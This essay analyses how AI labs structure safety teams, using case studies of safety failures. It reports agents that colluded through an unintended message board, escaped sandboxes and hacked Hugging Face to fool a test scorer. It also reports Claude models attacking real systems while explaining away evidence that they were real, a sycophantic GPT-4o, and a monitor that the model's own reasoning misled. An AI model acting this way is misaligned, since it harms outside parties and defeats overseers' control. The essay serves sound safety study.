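The researchers were the people most likely to object to the closure, and OpenAI had made it expensive for them to complain. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and that he hadn't known about it. Leike criticised the company publicly anyway, after he had resigned.

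### Work that a release depends on

A misuse team can make a much simpler case for its budget. If tests show that a new model could help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, the company can either keep the model to itself or build filters good enough to make a release defensible. If it chooses to build filters, its sales staff depend on the misuse team's work to have a model to sell.

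Anthropic is already in that position. It said in February 2026 that its most powerful models could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It sells them with filters, security against theft and continual tests for jailbreaks, and would have trouble justifying their release without the filters. Trusted users can get exemptions, so a vaccine laboratory, for example, might still get answers that the filters block for other users. Without these exemptions, the company would lose some of its most legitimate customers.

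The misuse team and the sales staff sometimes disagree about keeping customer data. Many businesses want a guarantee that Anthropic won't keep records of their conversations. Anthropic offers this to many customers but says that offering it to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. Investigators can't look for patterns across deleted conversations. Anthropic finished an internal report on the problem in March 2026, and in May decided against setting a public deadline for the next step. It says it is working on better rules for keeping data from certain future models.

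Commercial pressure is strongest when the team needs time. According to the Sun Journal, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure in spring 2024 to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks so the company could release GPT-4 Omni in May. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the model before the testing began. The company recognised the testers' job and expected them to do it, but didn't move the launch date back for them. A team can be safe from closure and still have too little time to do its work properly.

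A far-horizon team's research usually isn't about the next model, so the team rarely needs to delay a release. For the same reason, the company can close the team and still launch on schedule.

### Goals with dates

The roadmap Anthropic introduced in 2026 shows unusually clearly which teams can promise results by a certain date. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company calls its goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it. A manager who has publicly promised a result by January can make a stronger case for staff than one who hopes for an eventual breakthrough.

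The best example is the goal for internal red-teaming. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the people in its bounty programme combined by January 1, 2027. It had only moderate confidence that this would work. It then built an automated system and compared it with the bounty hunters on eight questions against each of three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or two each time, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic marked the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early.

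Anthropic set this test and judged the result, so it isn't an independent audit. But the bounty hunters had a financial incentive to succeed, so the test was more demanding than a score the company invented. The result is also easy to explain to an executive who knows nothing about filters.

Anthropic retired its alignment goal on October 19 while it considered what would work better. It had planned to check its training data against Claude's constitution, test each model's behaviour and use interpretability as part of those tests, all by October 1. Anthropic says it did much of this, though it tried its assessments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. The check on the training data found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. Anthropic has dated goals for security, safeguards, internal monitoring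 and policy, but none for alignment. Its only remaining promise under that heading is to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of deploying models trained on them.

Misuse teams seem to have an advantage over misalignment teams in getting and keeping funding, even though a company can group both by type of risk. If a red team finds a jailbreak, everyone can see what it found, and engineers can fix the filter and let the red team try again. A misalignment check that finds nothing new makes a weaker case for funding, because the check might be redundant or too weak, or the model might be fine.

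Still, a team without a dated goal can have plenty to do. Anthropic's *Alignment* lists a report from October 2026 on unintended things Claude models did during tests and internal use. Problems like these give the company an immediate reason to pay for alignment work.

Anthropic can also move its own deadlines. It set a May 15 deadline for a project on extreme security measures, then moved it to September 30 because it wanted the staff for more ordinary security improvements. It explained the change publicly, and the reason sounds sensible. But a team whose only protection is a published deadline has little protection if its employer changes its mind.

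### Defenders outside the company

Some teams are harder to cut because they do work the law requires. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The law defines catastrophic risks by what might happen, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

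The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter names four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation

Companies that sign also agree to decide who is responsible for managing such risks and to give those people adequate resources, including computing power. This clause would have been useful to the Superalignment team. A head of safety who can't get enough chips to test a model for these risks can now tell the company's lawyers that the company may be breaking a commitment to a regulator.

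Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a company to have a team with a particular name. OpenAI could divide the Preparedness team's work among several managers and still comply, as long as someone does the tests. The law therefore supports the work rather than the team, and that support is strongest for work on models the company already uses or is about to release. Loss of control is on the EU's list, so misalignment research gets some legal support too, but a company could probably comply without paying for research on models several generations away.

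Method teams have less legal support. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that governments shouldn't yet require companies to examine their models' internals, because it wasn't clear what such a law would ask for. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, an approach Anthropic had suggested to California. Under that kind of law, a company could still close its interpretability team as long as it updated its disclosure.

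State attorneys general have also obtained safety commitments from OpenAI. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) says these cover decisions such as how to test and supervise an unreleased model, and that OpenAI's nonprofit kept full control only in this area after the company restructured. If so, someone at the nonprofit has to answer for those decisions and will presumably want competent staff to make them.

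### What a method team offers

Interpretability researchers have several groups of supporters, although none has a regulator's power. The most obvious are the people the company wants to hire. A young scientist may prefer a team that publishes on how models think to one that tunes a filter and can't reveal how it works. Amodei's essay is partly a recruitment advertisement. He says this is an ideal time to join the field, urges neuroscientists to switch careers, and mentions that Anthropic is hiring.

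Other kinds of team publish too, though. Anthropic lists 35 posts by its interpretability researchers, compared with 50 by Alignment and 38 by the Frontier Red Team. The Frontier Red Team also has its own supporters, because it offers to look for security flaws in open-source software, and programmers who find this useful would notice if it stopped. Interpretability's advantage is a large outside field that can recognise good work and, as Amodei points out, do much of its own without enormous computing power. Because much of the work can be done without that power, an interpretability team is also cheaper to keep than one that needs a fifth of the company's chips.

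Interpretability also attracts commercial interest. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use it to gain an advantage in industries where customers need explanations. For instance, the law may require a bank to explain why it turned down a mortgage application. OpenAI held talks with the interpretability startup Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in one Goodfire researcher's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

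An interpretability team can now also show results within a year. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to put its activations into words and another to rebuild the activations from that description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the original information. Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The method also helped AI agents identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to its training data. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings in other ways.

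This is real progress, but Amodei had set a higher target. He wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is less than a month away if he meant the start of the year and about a year away if he meant the end. He estimated that something like a complete MRI scan of a model would take five to ten years.

Anthropic doesn't seem to be able to catch most problems with interpretability yet. Its recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, all include evidence from interpretability, but using a method in every assessment is much easier than catching most problems with it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and the team has put a lot of work into finding out why. If interpretability were already that reliable, it might have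 caught more of these problems before they happened.

The target may also be getting harder to reach. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes looking inside the model more important, but it also means there is more hidden reasoning to find.

The team has changed its plans accordingly. Lindsey says it used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully. Over the past year it has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had already made a similar change. Both teams survived, but their most ambitious work now has to compete with work that colleagues need soon.

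Method teams can also struggle to keep up with release dates. Anthropic had high confidence that it could meet most of its alignment goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability part. It warned that applying interpretability techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. For internal use, its Responsible Scaling Officer can let staff start using a model before the audit is complete. So the company might get the team's findings too late, even if it values them.

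### Which units lasted

The table lists units whose fate is reasonably clear, plus Preparedness, whose fate is disputed. Dashes mark dates and sizes that aren't firmly established.

| Unit | Basis | Founded | What became of it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Superalignment | Time horizon | July 2023 | Closed May 2024 | About 25 at closure |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Time horizon | — | Closed October 2024 | — |
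| OpenAI Mission Alignment | Mission, with a long horizon | September 2024 | Closed early 2026 | 7 |
| OpenAI Preparedness | Risk type and time horizon | October 2023 | Reportedly disbanded by August 2026; OpenAI denies it | — |
| OpenAI Safety Systems | Time horizon, later mostly method | By late 2023 | Still operating in 2026 | — |
| Anthropic Interpretability | Method | With the company | Still operating, with new priorities | — |
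| Anthropic Alignment | Mostly risk type | — | Still operating | — |
| Anthropic Frontier Red Team | Method, sorted by risk | — | Still operating | — |
| Google DeepMind AGI Safety and Alignment | Time horizon | — | Still operating | 30 to 50 in August 2024 |
| Google DeepMind responsibility team | Risk type | — | Due to move to Google's global affairs in September 2026 | About 90 |

All three clear closures were of long-horizon units at OpenAI, so they could reflect a weakness in that design or something particular to the company. The only long-horizon unit in the table from another company, Google DeepMind's, still exists. With so few cases, one more closure or survival could change the conclusion.

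A team's work may also continue after the team is closed. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought there might be a case for spreading the Superalignment researchers through the company, although he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Conversely, a team can keep its name while its work changes. Anthropic's interpretability team still exists, but someone who joined it to reverse-engineer an entire model might feel that much of the old programme had gone.

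The list is also biased towards famous teams. People noticed the end of Superalignment because a cofounder had led it and his co-leader resigned in protest. If a company quietly reassigned four people who worked on a lower-profile risk, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

### Leadership and money

Perhaps the team's design hardly mattered because OpenAI's leaders cared less about distant dangers than about products, as Salib (2024) argues in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*. He considers whether Superalignment might have become unnecessary and its leaders were just trying to keep their jobs. He finds this implausible because Sutskever and Leike could have found equally prestigious work making models more capable. Salib thinks it was reckless to close the team ten months after OpenAI described its subject as a threat to humanity, even if the company's views had changed.

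Salib is persuasive about the two leaders, but goes too far in saying that either OpenAI had turned against taking safety seriously or the people who left were delusional. Executives might have believed in the danger and still thought that work on current models was the best way to reduce it. Kahn reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by calling for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". This view suits a company with products to launch, but many safety researchers share it. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) also found that many dozens of employees were still working on AI safety after the closure.

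The timing of the shortages is a better test. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. He voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and stopped working at the company when Altman returned. Five of the sources said the shortages got worse after that. If Sutskever's influence was the main thing that mattered, the team should have had the computing power it needed between July and November.

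One source said it hadn't, and that the problems had been there from the start. Murati's reported remark that the promise was never realistic supports this. These accounts can all be true if the team was short of computing power under Sutskever and even shorter without him. Leadership would then explain much of the decline, but not why a team with a public promise and a cofounder in charge had trouble from the beginning.

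Later comments from OpenAI support Salib's view of its leaders' priorities. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that his outlook didn't fit much of traditional AI safety. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." A chief executive with that outlook is unlikely to protect a team working on long-term risks from budget cuts.

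Comparing companies also favours leadership as an explanation, because Google DeepMind kept a long-horizon team while OpenAI closed three. Within OpenAI, though, the evidence favours the team's design, since Safety Systems lasted under the same chief executive and commercial pressure as Superalignment. The comparison isn't perfect, because Safety Systems didn't lose a leader who had tried to fire Altman. But it probably didn't need a leader with that much influence, because OpenAI had to have someone protecting ChatGPT, whoever was in charge.

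The effect of commercial pressure on a team therefore seems to depend on its work. OpenAI hurried the people testing GPT-4 Omni because it wanted to launch the model, but it still wanted the tests. It could refuse Superalignment's requests for chips without delaying anything. Sutskever's support mattered so much because the team had no customers, launch date or regulator that would give OpenAI a reason to support it after he left.

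## What happens when a failure falls between teams?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during a test, and Anthropic soon found that Claude had done something similar. Each failure involved the work of several teams, and in each case the company had a warning, or records that contained one, before the public heard anything. The companies' reports partly describe who knew what and when. None was written to test team structure, so any conclusion about team boundaries is an inference.

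### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was measuring how good they were at hacking. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a weakness in software to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. It also switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to see the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

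The trouble started two months earlier, while OpenAI was training its research models. In May, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note for other agents in a shared service for installing software. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into a message board, which OpenAI hadn't intended. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unnamed internal team noticed some of this in late May. The table draws mainly on the technical report OpenAI published alongside that account.

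| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | No wider response followed |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents using the service as a message board | They advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found a serious break-in to the service, but their leaders didn't know about the message board | They closed the known routes and rebuilt the service, which wiped the board |
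| July 7 | The leaders still didn't see why the agents' messages mattered | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| July 17 | OpenAI had learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

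The agents had a new message board and internet access by July 8, a day after the tests restarted. They got into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. So the warning twice failed to reach the right people, first from the team that saw the activity in May and then from the on-call staff in June.

The event was hard to classify. The test was about misuse, since OpenAI wanted to know what a criminal could do with the model and which safeguards it would need. As in the invented malware case, the test also produced evidence about the model itself. The agents' behaviour was misalignment, because nobody had asked them to organize themselves or attack another company. The event was also a security breach, first of OpenAI's systems and then of Hugging Face's.

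In early July OpenAI handled it as a security breach. Locking the intruder out and repairing the weak spot makes sense after an ordinary break-in, but this intruder was the model being tested, and OpenAI restarted it two days later. That model had also been in training while the first message board existed. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorized communication, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't, had become more common over a training run that contributed to the model. Wiping the board deleted the messages but didn't make the model less likely to write new ones. A misalignment researcher would probably have pointed this out before the restart, though nobody can be sure.

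OpenAI already had tools that could have helped. It used AI monitors to read the chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It also found that the models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). A hacking test with the filters switched off seems to fit that description, but perhaps people thought the sandbox was enough protection.

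### What the agents were after

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the agents' motives. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) did so for METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and these often made mistakes. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

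Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, so they didn't need to steal the answers. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way. For many of them that was impossible, because their task had no intended solution that worked. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

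OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver, but it also describes their worries about the scorer. Which explanation is right affects who should fix the problem. If the agents mainly wanted answers, the people who run the test could store the answers more securely. If the agents were preoccupied with their scores, the cause probably lies in their training, and the same behaviour could appear in any scored task. Both explanations could be partly right, since hundreds of agents took part over several days.

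Someone also needed to be responsible for the impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An impossible task is a minor nuisance to someone measuring hacking ability, because every model scores zero on it, but it's a good way for someone studying misalignment to find out what a model does when honest work can't succeed. A team responsible only for accurate scores would have had little reason to remove those tasks or worry about what agents did with them.

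METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the warnings, so the timeline of who knew what comes from OpenAI alone. It leaves out relevant details, such as which team saw the signs in May and whom that team told.

OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour may not "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is writing rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. Forlini reports that automated alerts now go to safety, security and research staff together, and that they are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. These changes mostly concern who has the right to make decisions. OpenAI merged its safety and research teams the same month, but a merger alone wouldn't have given on-call staff a rule for when to stop a test.

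### Anthropic's changing diagnosis

On July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the break-in, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three in which Claude models had got into the real systems of outside organizations. The earliest dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August the company found a fourth, from January, that its search had missed. The evidence had been in the transcripts for months before the company looked for it.

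An outside company, Irregular, had built these tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither knew. Anthropic says that either company could have reviewed the logs or transcripts more thoroughly. Reorganizing Anthropic's own teams would not have removed the boundary between the two companies, but Anthropic could have made someone responsible for checking Irregular's setup.

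In April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that this effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It may have missed them because tests against made-up companies looked harmless.

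In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been writing in its chain of thought that everything around it was simulated, as its instructions said. By September 9, Anthropic had instead concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that the internet was real, and had recklessly pursued its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic regretted basing such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said.

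The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results it had seen during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of these results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

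The researchers also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model said the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45%. It gave up its original route only when the researchers added an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet.

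Anthropic also questioned the model partway through the task and used interpretability tools to examine its activations. The activations gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from what was going on inside it. Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The replays seem more convincing on this question, since they don't depend on the model's account of itself.

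This investigation needed people who understood hacking, alignment, interpretability, monitoring and training. Anthropic has separate teams for several of these, but it credits the assessment to its Alignment team. That team apparently led the investigation and used whatever methods it needed, although the company's reports don't explain how the teams divided the work.

The combination led to a discovery that monitoring specialists might have missed. When the investigators ran one of Anthropic's monitors on the old Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Seeing the reasoning helped OpenAI's monitors, since its agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. A team that tested its monitor only on OpenAI's agents could easily have concluded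 that reading the chain of thought always helps.

Anthropic's alignment checks before release hadn't revealed how serious the problem was. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Designing such a test takes knowledge of both hacking exercises and misalignment, so each group of specialists could easily have overlooked it. Anthropic has since built one. In that test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

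An earlier decision about training probably contributed too. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks meant to teach appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when something legitimately blocks the way. Employees found the version trained without these tasks much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. The evidence about usability was much stronger than the evidence about alignment, and nobody seems to have ignored a clear warning.

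### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI had faced a similar choice in April 2025, when it was updating GPT-4o. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, they seem to have made the model much too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

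The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health, but it used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on AI, but their work hadn't become part of the launch process.

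People who talked to the model had doubts. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but they were more concerned with its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees told the New York Times about a clearer warning. In the Khaleej Times version of that investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a member of the Model Behavior team says the team found the update off because it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. The team's Slack channel about the problem suggests that some people had a name for it. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, says management approved the release despite the team's warning.

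The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both it reached the people making the decision. OpenAI says it considered holding back the update because of the testers' doubts, then released it because users had responded well. It calls this "the wrong call". The failed handover was therefore an earlier one, between the researchers who studied emotional reliance and the staff who ran the launch tests. The Model Behavior team had no sycophancy test, which might have given it a number to set against the user ratings, so its members had to argue from how the model felt to them.

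OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. That gives people who notice something odd a better chance of stopping a launch, though executives still have to decide how odd the behaviour must be to justify blocking it.

### Would other boundaries have helped?

Suppose OpenAI had divided its teams by time horizon in May 2026. People who study future AI have worried for years about models that cooperate without permission, so a team like Superalignment might have seen why the message board mattered sooner than an on-call engineer. Such a team would also naturally have studied the research model. But it would still have needed someone else to stop the tests, so the gap would probably have moved to that handover. With GPT-4o, this division could have made things worse. People concerned with advanced AI were well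 aware of the danger of models that seek human approval above all else, but the product team would have handled an update to the current chatbot.

Dividing teams into misuse and misalignment might have caught the GPT-4o problem, since Google DeepMind's plan counts flattery as misalignment. But the misalignment team would have needed the power to block a launch, and in April 2025 the tests that could do so at OpenAI were mostly about malicious users. The same division could miss problems in the hacking tests, because the misuse team would run them with the safeguards off while the misalignment team monitored models elsewhere. To prevent this, the misalignment team would have to be able to monitor every run, including other teams' tests. OpenAI now requires its chain-of-thought monitors on all training and evaluations in which its strongest models use tools, which achieves much the same thing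 without changing how the teams are divided.

Anthropic's assessment shows the value of method specialists, but they did that work after the harm. Before the harm, teams divided by method could easily have built an accurate hacking test and an effective monitor without anyone connecting the two. OpenAI was in roughly that position in July, whatever its teams were called. In the GPT-4o case, the user trials and the hands-on testing gave conflicting results. Better specialists would have made each result more reliable, but someone above them would still have had to choose between the two.

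All three designs divide up AI safety staff, but most of the people who responded to the Hugging Face incident in early July worked on computer security. Regrouping the safety researchers wouldn't have involved any of them in OpenAI's decision to restart the tests. During its security drive, Anthropic similarly overlooked tests that its alignment and hacking specialists had good reason to care about.

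### Haste and weak security

A simpler explanation is that the companies were in a hurry and careless about security. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar sees the Hugging Face incident mainly as a failure of containment and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. McKerchar thinks the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome. If a test is properly sealed, nobody has to work out in time whether a strange event is misuse or misalignment.

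Anthropic agrees that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Haste also seems to have played a part. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed tasks. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after opening a security incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely tracking what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring".

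Weak security explains Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Claude reached the internet through a connection someone had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox the company had tested. Stronger isolation would still have helped OpenAI, which has since added more layers. But a company that tests models that are increasingly good at hacking should expect some of them to find flaws its engineers have missed, and then someone has to recognise what is happening. Security had nothing to do with the GPT-4o case, where the simplest explanation is that OpenAI's leaders trusted the user ratings too much.

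It's also hard to separate weak security from unclear responsibility. Anthropic's failure to check whether its partner's tests were sealed was poor security practice, but it may have happened because checking was nobody's job. This reasoning can go too far, since almost any mistake can be blamed afterwards on a job nobody had. The alert of June 27 is the best evidence against blaming team boundaries. OpenAI's on-call staff recognized the connection between the hacking test and the message board eleven days before the agents built a new one, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

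## Should safety teams be separate from research and product teams?

Before a company divides its safety staff by time horizon, risk or method, it has to decide whether safety should have its own teams. It could instead put safety staff among the researchers who train the models, under the same managers, and OpenAI moved in that direction in 2026. This probably helps with daily work, because problems are easier to fix during training than a week before launch. It works less well for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, since the managers in charge will usually want to release it. But a company can keep most of its safety staff close to research and have people with a different boss and budget make that decision. OpenAI has parts of such an arrangement, although its executives can overrule the staff committee at its centre.

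### The July merger

In July 2026, Zeff reported in WIRED that Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems organization since 2024, was leaving after a reorganization. The reorganization put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment and a vice president of research, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

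Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and had greatly shortened the time between releases, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

Simple arithmetic supports Chen. Suppose a safety team needs two weeks to examine a finished model and report its findings. That is about 8% of the time between releases if the company releases a model every six months, but a third if it releases one every six weeks. On the shorter schedule, the company can hurry the examination or start it while the model is still in training. Starting early only works if the safety staff know what the researchers are doing.

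According to TNW, critics worry that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. The merger was also the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. The memo changed whom the safety staff report to, but not necessarily what they work on or who approves a release. The effect could be quite small or very large, depending on how Glaese handles a conflict between a launch date and a bad test result.

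### What happened to Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and pointed to its leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain.

Both accounts describe senior people who are each responsible for one subject, and TNW adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself instead. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), this was the only change to the team. The accounts differ on whether the people who remain are still a team. The Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article on August 18. OpenAI could easily have settled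 the dispute by naming a new head of preparedness, but its statement didn't name one.

People could have had much the same argument a year earlier. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had distributed its preparedness work across several teams working on areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. OpenAI advertised for a single head of preparedness that December and filled the job in February. By August, it had divided the work by subject.

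The arrangements of 2025 and 2026 are both "distributed", the first by stage of work and the second by type of danger. In 2025, a biological danger might have passed from the people who studied the ability to the people who tested for it, and then to the people who built protections. In 2026, one lead can follow that danger through all three stages. This means fewer handovers for each danger, but the biology lead has less reason to know what the cybersecurity lead has found. TNW concluded that no single team now has a complete view. Jain might, since all the leads report to her, but she also runs the rest of the safety organization.

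OpenAI did show restraint soon after the change. It announced on August 18 that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest planned release for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI also warned that its next model, Astra, might reach its framework's critical level for cyberattacks. So somebody was still applying the Preparedness team's rules, though TNW noted that OpenAI hadn't said who made the decision. However, the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and executives are unusually willing to pause after an embarrassment like that. A pause without a recent incident would be stronger evidence.

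### Dividing the work by stage

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described another way to divide the work, sorting the company's protections by a model's stage between training and release. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its protections. The table is based on the summary in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
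|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and businesses use it | Alignment, filters and later investigations |

During training, OpenAI doesn't yet know whether a model behaves well, so it cuts the model off from the internet and monitors it closely. Employees then start using the model in their jobs, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Isolation is much less useful then, so the model's own good behaviour matters more. OpenAI tests that behaviour beforehand, partly by replaying records of real programming work to see what the model would do. After release, many strangers can try to misuse the model, and investigators look for patterns across many accounts.

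OpenAI is strictest with research models, which have no customers. Its reasons are that these models haven't finished their safety training, that researchers sometimes run them in enormous groups (the company's example is 10,000 agents on one maths problem), and that nobody looks at most of what a model does in training. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a safety organization built around launches could easily have paid it too little attention.

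An incident on September 20 shows how the first stage works. An agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable model until October 1 while it looked for the cause and added two further barriers. The response was far better than in May, when a team noticed forbidden internet access but no wider response followed. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so nearly all the delay in a similar case would come from people deciding whether to give the order.

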